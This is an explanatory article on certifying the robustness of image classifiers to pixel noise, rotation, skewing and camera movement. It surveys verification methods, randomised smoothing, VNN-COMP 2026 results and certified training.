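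The argument does not carry over directly to rotation or skewing. Rotating a picture by five degrees blurs it slightly and cuts off its corners, and rotating it back does not restore what was lost. The set of images that a program generates from the altered picture may therefore not include the original. A check on incoming pictures would need a larger set that allows for some noise and for unknown content at the edges.

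## Proving that small pixel changes cannot alter the class

Verifiers calculate a lower bound on the margin that holds for every image in a norm ball. If this bound is positive, the classifier provably assigns the same class to every image in the ball.

An invented classifier with only two pixels shows how this works. Both pixels have the value 0.5 and the $L_\infty$ limit is 0.1, so each ranges over [0.4, 0.6]. The margin is

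$$m = 0.25 - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. One of the two ReLU terms is therefore always zero, and the margin is 0.25 minus the difference between the pixels. That difference is at most 0.2, so the margin never falls below 0.05 and the classifier is robust. Real networks cannot be simplified this way, so a verifier has to work through them layer by layer.

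### Intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of each value from the ranges of the values that feed into it. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does $x_2 - x_1$. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the class stays the same.

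The bound is too low because intervals don't account for how values depend on each other. A margin of −0.15 would require each pixel to be brighter than the other by 0.2, which is impossible. For a general limit $\varepsilon$, intervals give $0.25 - 4\varepsilon$, while the true minimum is $0.25 - 2\varepsilon$, so they can prove robustness only for limits below 0.0625, half the true threshold of 0.125. Their advantage is speed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes interval propagation as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

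### Linear bounds

Write $t = x_1 - x_2$, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Over this range, the graph of ReLU($t$) is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line between its two ends never falls below it, which gives

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(t) \le 0.5t + 0.1, \qquad \operatorname{ReLU}(-t) \le -0.5t + 0.1.$$

When we add the two bounds, $t$ cancels and leaves 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which proves robustness. Unlike the intervals, the lines account for one term falling as the other rises.

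A ReLU whose input is never negative outputs it unchanged, and one whose input is never positive always outputs zero. Only ReLUs whose input can have either sign need an approximation. If the input $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, the output is bounded above by the line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and below by the line $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a lot. The lower lines do not affect the calculation above, but they affect an upper bound on the same margin, and verifying deep networks requires bounds in both directions. The upper bound is 0.45 with slopes of 1 and 0 for the two ReLUs, but equal slopes lower it to 0.25, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradients to tune these slopes.

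The linear lower bound gives the exact minimum margin in this example, but it usually doesn't. At $t = 0$ each line is 0.1 too high, so the bound is 0.05 although the true margin is 0.25. This error doesn't affect the minimum here because the margin is smallest at the ends of the range. In a deep network, such errors widen the ranges in later layers, which makes the lines in those layers less accurate too.

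### Branch and bound

Another way to remove the error is to split the problem at $t = 0$. When $t \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $t$ and the second is zero, so the margin is $0.25 - t$, which is at least 0.05. The other half gives the same result by symmetry. Once the signs are known, even plain interval arithmetic gives this bound.

Branch and bound automates this:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case is finished.
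2. Otherwise, look for a real input with a negative margin. If there is one, stop and report it as a counterexample.
3. If not, choose an undecided ReLU, split the case according to the sign of its input, and repeat for both halves.

A verifier that calculates only one set of bounds is incomplete, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the class can change. If each pixel can range over [0.3, 0.7], the linear bound on the margin is −0.15, and the pair (0.7, 0.3) has that margin, so the class does change. Interval bounds also gave −0.15 for the smaller range, where the classifier is robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier determines whether the classifier is robust in both cases.

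Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check. Fifty of them allow up to $2^{50}$ sign combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second. Good bounds settle many combinations at once, but not always enough to make checking the rest practical. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

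Two networks that always give the same outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. If a value $z$ in a network always lies between 0.1 and 0.5, replacing it with 0.3 + ReLU($z$ − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − $z$) changes no output but adds two undecided ReLUs. A benchmark called ReluSplitter uses this general idea to make existing problems harder by turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones without changing what the network computes.

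### Bounding how fast the scores change

A quicker certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. The two-pixel margin changes by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit of $L_2$ distance. It starts at 0.25, so no pixel change shorter than 0.25/$\sqrt2$, or about 0.177, can bring it to zero.

For a large network, the easy way to get such a constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, the constants are 2 for the layer that subtracts the pixels, 1 for the ReLUs and $\sqrt2$ for the final sum. The product is about 2.83, twice the true value, so the certified distance shrinks to 0.088. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to avoid much of this loss. Their layers typically have a constant of at most 1, and training increases the margins. Certifying an input then takes a single run of the network.

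### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier, because it never looks inside the network. It builds a new classifier $g$ that adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that the original classifier $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the share of votes for the winning class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that $g$ keeps its answer for every change with an $L_2$ length below

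$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If only $p_A$ is known, setting $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1 - p_A$, gives $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the image's movement. Among all classifiers that initially give a class the same share of the votes, this is the one for which that share falls fastest. A share that starts at $\Phi(a)$ falls to $\Phi(a - r/\sigma)$ after a move of length $r$, and reaches one half when $r = \sigma a$. Proving a larger radius requires knowing more about $f$ than its vote shares.

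For the two-pixel classifier with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 92.3% of noisy copies keep the correct class, which gives a certified radius of 0.142. The smoothed classifier changes its answer at a distance of about 0.177. The certified radius is smaller because the formula allows for the worst possible classifier. This radius still just covers the corners of the original square, which are 0.141 from the centre.

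Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a real network exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with $\sigma = 0.25$, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate its share. The method then replaces the estimate with a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and gives no answer if the bound is below one half.

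This caution reduces the radius. For the two-pixel classifier, 10,000 samples would typically give a lower bound of about 91.5% and a radius of 0.137, which no longer reaches the corners. A 0.1% chance of an unjustified certificate per image still allows up to ten of them on average over 10,000 test images.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on the share is about 99.93%, so with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius cannot exceed 0.80. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image would require a radius of 1.74. More noise would raise the cap but also make the images harder to classify.

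### Which tools won VNN-COMP 2026

In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues published results from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, covering 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 properties in total. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

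| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α stands for the slopes it tunes, and the β for a method that incorporates the conditions from each split into the bounds. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the approximation, and uses an exact optimisation solver on smaller networks. It scored the full 100 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

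Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, by combining several known techniques with a new branch-and-bound solver.

These are the winner's results on the main image classification benchmarks with pixel changes:

| Images | Weights in the network | Limit on the change | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
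| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks trained to be provable | not stated | 2/255 and 8/255; 1/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | not stated | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
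| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15, presumably grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | not stated | 25 | 127 | 28 |

The designers often chose hard cases, so the shares of proved properties are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they left out images that a basic linear method could verify.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16, although some allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the transformer properties unresolved, even though VGG16 has about two thousand times as many weights as those networks. Transformers contain functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. No tool proved any road-sign property. On the networks trained to be provable, every tool failed on 21 of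 the 60 properties.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, while the competition's winner reported 123. ACT's result needs independent confirmation, because a false proof can be refuted in the competition only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

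Two image benchmarks tested geometric changes. On MetaRoom, which uses tiny camera movements, the winner proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, though these counterexamples may mix pixels from different views. On the sheared digits, it proved 64 of 72 properties and found counterexamples to the other eight. Five other tools also solved all 72.

### When a counterexample counts

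Checking a counterexample means running the network on it and looking at the answer, but the computer's rounding can change that answer. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore assign different classes to a picture very close to a class boundary.

Earlier competitions dealt with this by letting counterexamples violate the stated conditions slightly, which changes the problem. Suppose the two pixels each range over [0.3751, 0.6249]. The smallest possible margin is 0.0002, so the classifier is robust. If the rules let each pixel go outside its range by 0.0002, the pair (0.6251, 0.3749) counts as a counterexample with a margin of −0.0002. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it under the rules.

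In 2026, the input had to meet the stated conditions exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and checked the output. If the output missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not count against a tool that claimed a proof. This rule stops rounding allowances from causing a true property to be judged false, but it does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases, because ONNX Runtime rounds numbers too.

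### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Most networks with good certificates come from certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on an attacked image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods based on loose interval bounds currently give the best results, although tighter bounds might seem better. De Palma attributes this to the smoother behaviour of interval bounds during training.

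A method called MTL-IBP mixes the two kinds of loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{verified}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attacked}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slopes above) makes the network easier to certify but usually lowers its clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods across a range of these trade-offs. They find that many published networks were poorly tuned and that recent methods have improved less than their papers suggested, especially at larger limits.

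The table lists recent results for CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ limits. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, trains a provable network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The other networks come from VNN-COMP 2026.

| Limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Most the true robustness could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
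| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

The last column is the accuracy under AutoAttack for CC-Dist. For the competition networks, it adds the images on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, the wider network may well be more robust, but the verifier could not finish the proofs.

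De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than ReLU networks at 8/255. They are also strong under $L_2$ limits. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 85.6% for an earlier design called SLL, trained with extra generated images. Its certified accuracy is 76.8% at an $L_2$ distance of 36/255 (0.14) and 53.3% at 108/255 (0.42).

### Why certified accuracy is so far below robust accuracy

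The best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 is 75.28%, about 40 points above the certified accuracies in the table. Very little of this gap is due to unfinished proofs or undiscovered attacks on the provable networks. For CC-Dist, accuracy under AutoAttack is only 1.35 points higher than certified accuracy.

De Palma's experiments help break down the rest. A seven-layer network with ordinary adversarial training, the model that CC-Dist imitates, reached 41.62% under AutoAttack, so roughly 34 of the 40 points separate the leaderboard's best model from a small network without certified training. Training the same seven-layer design for provable robustness lowered robust accuracy by another 5 points and clean accuracy from 78.16% to 55.13%.

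Loose bounds still cause much of the gap, because they determine which networks people can certify at all. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the adversarially trained networks for up to 600 seconds per image. On the first 500 test images, it certified none at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255, even though 73.26% of all test images survived AutoAttack at 2/255. Researchers therefore have to train networks specifically to be provable and accept lower accuracy. Making those networks larger does not reliably help, since the wider network has slightly lower certified accuracy at 8/255.

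Interval-based training also rules out some robust designs. The two-pixel classifier is robust because its two ReLU terms can never both be large, but intervals give it a margin of −0.15. Training on that bound would push the weights away from this robust solution.

Adversarial examples that attacks miss are harder to measure. The competition's SoundnessBench consists of artificial problems, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. On these, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches with PGD alone, found none. Attacks on CC-Dist at 8/255 can have missed adversarial examples for at most 1.35% of images on average, because the other images that withstood the attacks were proved robust. No comparable limit exists for the leaderboard's best model.

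## Proving that skewing, rotation or camera movement cannot alter the class

Verifiers for pixel noise start with a range of values for each pixel and carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. Before such a verifier can handle rotation, skewing or camera movement, a program must turn the permitted range of angles or skews into bounds on every pixel. The bounds must be sound, meaning that they hold for every angle or skew in the range, including those the program never tried.

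Bounding each pixel with a fixed range is sound but too loose, because it lets neighbouring pixels vary independently. Suppose turning a picture by 10 degrees brightens one pixel steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 and its neighbour from 0.3 to 0.7, so the neighbour is always 0.1 brighter. If the verifier instead bounds each pixel with a linear function of the angle, subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the angle and leaves a difference of 0.1.

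### How DeepG bounds one pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that calculates such lines. DeepG treats the whole transformation as a single function, the pixel's value plotted against the angle, because bounding each operation separately, from the sines and cosines to the interpolation, adds error at every step. For skews of up to 10% in either direction, DeepG certified 38% of images, while bounding each operation separately certified 12% with linear bounds and none with ranges.

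The group's example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit over rotations from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. DeepG finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a few random angles. Then use linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the straight line that comes closest to these samples on average without rising above any of them.
2. Calculate how far this line could rise above the true curve between the samples, using a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change.
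3. Lower the line by that amount.

With five samples, the fitted line was 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

| Angle φ | Pixel's value | Fitted line | Lowered line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not sampled | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The pixel stays bright for about the first 20 degrees and then darkens quickly. The fitted line touches the curve at 0.1 and 0.7 radians and lies below the other samples. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because its value at an angle of zero is 1.07 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

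For the second step, let $L$ be the most that the gap between line and curve can change per radian. In any piece of the range with width $h$,

$$\text{excess anywhere} \;\le\; \text{excess at the midpoint} + \tfrac12 L h.$$

If $L$ is 2, the piece is 0.1 radians wide and the line is 0.01 above the curve at the midpoint, the line is at most $0.01 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.11$ above the curve anywhere in that piece. Halving the width of the piece halves the second term. DeepG keeps dividing the piece with the largest possible excess until it has found the maximum excess to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the search returned 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the line could be up to 0.10 above the curve, and DeepG lowered it by that amount.

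The limit $L$ depends on how fast the sampling point moves across the original picture and how much neighbouring pixels differ. Under rotation, a point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree. If it moves straight from a black pixel towards a white one, the sampled value rises by about 0.17 per degree.

DeepG calculates an upper line the same way, but raises it instead of lowering it. At 0.2 radians, the lowered line guarantees a pixel value of at least 0.79, whereas a single range for all angles would need a lower limit of 0.44 or less. When the permitted range of angles is wide, DeepG divides it into pieces and calculates new lines for each, and the verifier must succeed on every piece. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images, compared with 7.1% for plain ranges.

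Training affects these shares as much as the bounds do. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 12.0% of digits on an ordinary MNIST network and 20.2% on one trained against noise. Training on shifted digits raised the share to 46.5%, and combining the two raised it to 77.0%. Noise training helps because the gap between the two lines acts like noise on each pixel, and the proof succeeds only if the network still classifies the digit correctly despite that noise.

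### Several lines per pixel

One straight line fits badly when a pixel brightens and then darkens, as when a thin white stroke passes over it. Suppose the pixel's value is $1-|\kappa|$ as the parameter $\kappa$ goes from −1 to 1. No single upper line is tighter overall than the constant 1. If the verifier uses both $1+\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$ as upper bounds, together they match the pixel's value exactly.

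Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, built bounds of this kind. They divide the range, fit one line to each part and then apply DeepG's slope limit and shift. Unlike DeepG, they pass all the lines to the verifier at once, so it runs only once for the whole range. On 50 MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, with 30 minutes per digit, they compared one line with two:

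| Change | Certified with one line | Certified with two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 20% | 48% |
| Skew, factor 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, factor 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Shift, setting 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

Extra lines cannot remove all the slack, because the permitted region has to be convex. In the example above, the pixel reaches 1 in the middle of the range, but the best lower bound is still 0 everywhere. Extra lines also help less when the range is already narrow. DeepG certified 54.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with skews of up to 2%. A stronger verifier raised this to 65.0% with single lines, and the second line added only one more percentage point.

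### Fast ranges and matching training

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) returns to plain ranges and makes them fast enough to use during training. Its verifier, FGV, runs on a graphics processor. The sampling positions and interpolation weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV calculates them once and reuses them for a whole batch of pictures. It also skips the weights that are zero, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

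The matching training method, CGT, picks a new random angle for each small batch of training pictures. It combines the ordinary loss at that angle with the worst-case loss, computed from FGV's ranges, over a small interval around it. Networks trained this way can often be verified using plain ranges, which takes little compute. For 30-degree MNIST rotations, the group certified 94.2% of all 10,000 test images at 0.00045 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, they certified 63.2% of the full test set and 65% of the 100 images used for DeepG. DeepG also certified 65% of those 100, but on a network with 71.2% clean accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the CGT network.

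Yang and colleagues also tested a network that predicts a steering angle from a road picture. After ordinary training, the guaranteed range of its predictions under a two-degree rotation in either direction was 180 degrees, too wide to guarantee anything. After CGT, the range averaged 5.43 degrees, and the network's error on unrotated pictures fell from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees.

The weakness of ranges is that they need very narrow pieces. Dividing a piece into ten makes each pixel's range about ten times narrower. Where the curve is smooth, it makes the gap between curve and line about a hundred times smaller, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. (At the kinks where interpolation moves to a new set of pixels, the gap shrinks only tenfold.)

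### Super-DeepG

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept DeepG's lines but rewrote the calculation for a graphics processor. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces two slow parts:

- Linear programming is unnecessary when there is only one parameter, because an optimal line always passes through two of the samples. With ten samples there are only 45 pairs to try, and the program can test them for all pixels at once.
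- Instead of repeatedly dividing the worst piece, it divides the range evenly from the start and checks all the pieces together. For one degree of MNIST rotation, about 250 pieces are enough for a tolerance of 0.001.

The group ran both tools on the first 100 test images, using DeepG's networks.

| Images and permitted change | Correct when unaltered | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
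|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, skew ±2% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4.30 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, skew ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.71 |

The rotation results cover a practical range, and on MNIST the tools certified every digit that the network had classified correctly. The skews are far smaller. A 2% skew means a factor $k$ between −0.02 and 0.02, which shifts the top edge of a 32-pixel image by at most about a third of a pixel.

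Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster than DeepG, partly because of the hardware. DeepG has no version for graphics processors and ran on an older 20-core CPU, while Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia V100. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG was slower on their machine than in the original paper. In their test, DeepG took 48.38 seconds per digit and certified 86% of the MNIST images, while Yang and colleagues had measured 19.12 seconds for the same share.

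FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CGT, taking about one second per image, but FGV needed pieces of 0.0002 degrees and Super-DeepG only 0.0125. On the CIFAR-10 network trained without CGT, FGV certified at most 23% of images, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. Ranges become exact as the pieces shrink to single angles, so rounding errors may explain why FGV stopped improving.

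Super-DeepG also gained more from narrower pieces than it would have from extra lines. With six-degree pieces, it certified 86 of the MNIST digits, while the piecewise-linear method certified 91. With one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees and 48% for skews of up to 2%, using a network that had no geometric training and classified 59% of unaltered pictures correctly.

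### Why an uncertified image may still be safe

A proof can fail even when no rotation in the range can change the class. With the rotation range split into six-degree pieces, Super-DeepG failed to certify 12 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST digits. With one-degree pieces it certified all 98, so the 12 failures were due to loose bounds.

A verifier's counterexample may be a picture that satisfies the bounds but that no angle or skew produces. This appears to have happened in Batten and colleagues' tests on a two-layer network. With one line per pixel, the verifier certified 20% of the skewed digits and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, it certified 26%. If the proofs are sound, at least 6% of the digits, or three of the 50, had a reported counterexample although no permitted skew could change the network's classification. To show that a classifier fails, someone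 has to find the actual skew, produce the picture and run the network on it.

The proofs depend on a correct slope limit. If the limit is too low, the program shifts the lines too little, and they can cross the true curve between samples. Durand and colleagues list several corrections to the piecewise-linear code. Among other errors, it had skipped some angles when looking for the steepest slope and left a term out of the limit. Super-DeepG also takes its slope limits from this code, so its certificates need to be checked for the same errors.

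### Extending the bounds to a moving camera

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended this approach from rotation and skewing to camera movement. They replaced the affine formula with the homography between two views of a flat surface. They kept the three steps and used two lines for each bound.

Perspective complicates the slope limit. When the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, the sampling point for an output pixel in column $u$ moves across the original at a rate of

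$$\frac{du_0}{d\psi} = \frac{f\,\big[f^2+(u-x_c)^2\big]}{\big[f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi\big]^2}$$

columns per radian, where $f$ is the focal length and $x_c$ the centre column. In the 32-pixel example with a focal length of 32, this is 0.56 columns per degree at the centre before the camera turns. At the right edge, after a five-degree turn, it is 0.77. The rate becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, which happens at the right edge after a turn of about 63 degrees. At that point the pixel looks at a right angle to the camera's original direction. The group restricts the range to much smaller turns, where the limit is finite.

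The flat-scene assumption matters only when the camera changes position. The tested versions then treat the picture as flat ground seen by a level camera. Moving this camera sideways produces an exact skew, because the near ground at the bottom of the frame shifts more than the distant ground above it. The skew factor is the distance moved divided by the camera's height. Moving one metre therefore gives a factor of 0.1 at a height of 10 metres and 0.01 at 100 metres.

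The group tested each movement separately on 100 images from each dataset. The percentages are the share of cases in which the verifier proved that a correct answer would not change.

| Camera movement | Range | Effect on the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0 to 5° | perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
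| Yaw (left or right) | 0 to 5° | perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | skew | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | vertical stretch | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Results were best for rolls and sideways movements. Durand and colleagues point out that these are affine changes, which training images often include. Another likely reason is that pitch and yaw move the object several pixels off centre, while a roll keeps it in the middle. MNIST digits are all centred, so a network trained only on them has no training examples near the edge.

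The 61% for a five-degree roll is not directly comparable with Super-DeepG's 98% for 30 degrees either way, because the networks differ. Super-DeepG's MNIST network was trained on rotated digits as well as noise. Durand and colleagues used standard competition networks and computed bounds for the whole range of angles at once.

On the road signs, the verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases (100 images, six movements each), so about 30% remain undecided. The others presumably ended with a counterexample inside the bounds, which may not be a real view. Durand and colleagues note that earlier tests had already found these networks fragile under ordinary pixel noise, so the zeros are weak evidence about camera movement in particular. The same uncertainty affects a wider CIFAR-10 network, where the group certified 6% of cases for yaw and 50 of the 100 timed out. The true share of robust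 cases could be from 6% to 56%, or higher if some of the counterexamples are not real views.

### Larger turns and empty borders

The share of certified MNIST digits falls quickly as the camera is allowed to turn further:

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

A wider range may contain more angles that really fool the network, and it also makes the lines fit less well. The experiment cannot separate these two possible causes. Dividing the range into narrow pieces would remove most of the second cause, as it did for Super-DeepG. In principle, Super-DeepG's method could use the slope limits for camera movement, which would make it fast enough to use many narrow pieces. The current method took an average of 1,859 seconds to generate the bounds for CIFAR-10.

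How a program fills the empty border has a smaller effect. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, the verifier certified 34% of cases with black borders and 42% with borders that repeated or mirrored the edge of the picture. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, it certified between 7% and 9% with every type of border. On the road signs, the share stayed at zero with mirrored borders.

### The runway classifier

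Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. The network's training included random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random changes of perspective, and it classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly.

The verifier certified 16% of the images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and 1% when it could rotate by one degree. An aircraft on approach routinely tilts by more than one degree. The result gives a regulator almost no evidence of robustness, although the classifier may still be correct on images that the verifier could not certify. It also suggests that random augmentation, which aims at average accuracy, does not produce a network that current methods can certify. The group had not used adversarial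 or certified training, methods that raised the certified share in the earlier rotation experiments.

### Voting over random angles

Randomised smoothing for noise takes a vote over copies of the picture with random pixel changes. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) randomises the angle instead. The program rotates the picture by many random angles drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The formula for the certified radius is the same, but the radius is now an angle. If $\sigma$ is 20 degrees and the winning class gets at least 93.3% of the votes, the answer cannot change for any rotation of less than 30 degrees. Large radii are easier to reach than with pixel noise because rotated copies stay clear, while strong noise obscures the picture.

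The proof assumes that rotating a picture twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. Interpolation breaks this rule because each rotation blurs the picture a little more. Fischer and colleagues estimate the largest $L_2$ difference between the two results and use ordinary pixel smoothing to make the classifier tolerate a difference of that size. If their estimate can fail with probability $\rho$, they subtract $\rho$ from the top class's share and add it to the second class's. In the example, a 1% chance of failure reduces the radius from 30 to about 28.5 degrees.

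The defense has three versions, with guarantees of different strengths. The weakest ignores interpolation errors and gives only a heuristic guarantee. Another estimates how often the certificate holds across images like those in the dataset. The strongest applies to a single incoming picture that an attacker may already have rotated. It calculates a range for every pixel of the unknown original, then bounds the interpolation error for all originals within those ranges. These steps are needed because rotating the picture back does not restore the original. They take a lot of computation, and the certified angles are smaller. The reported certificates cover rotations of up to 30 degrees on 50% of inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

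*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses different methods for different transformations. Two brightness changes combine into one, so voting over random brightness levels can certify them directly. For rotation and scaling, *TSS* samples many angles or sizes and uses pixel smoothing to certify a small $L_2$ ball around each resulting picture. A slope limit then bounds how far any picture between two samples can lie from the nearest one. If the balls are large enough to cover these gaps, the certificate holds for the whole range.

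This method certified 30.4% of full-size ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Li and colleagues report certifying 70.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 62.5% for DeepG. No result for DeepG or the descendants described above covers full-size ImageNet.

These certificates hold only with high probability, and they cover the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. Yang and colleagues object that such methods may declare an unsafe range robust and can need up to 10,000 runs of the network per picture. The risk of a false certificate is the less serious problem, because users can set it very low and software bugs can also invalidate a deterministic proof. The number of runs is a bigger obstacle for a car or an aircraft that needs an immediate answer.

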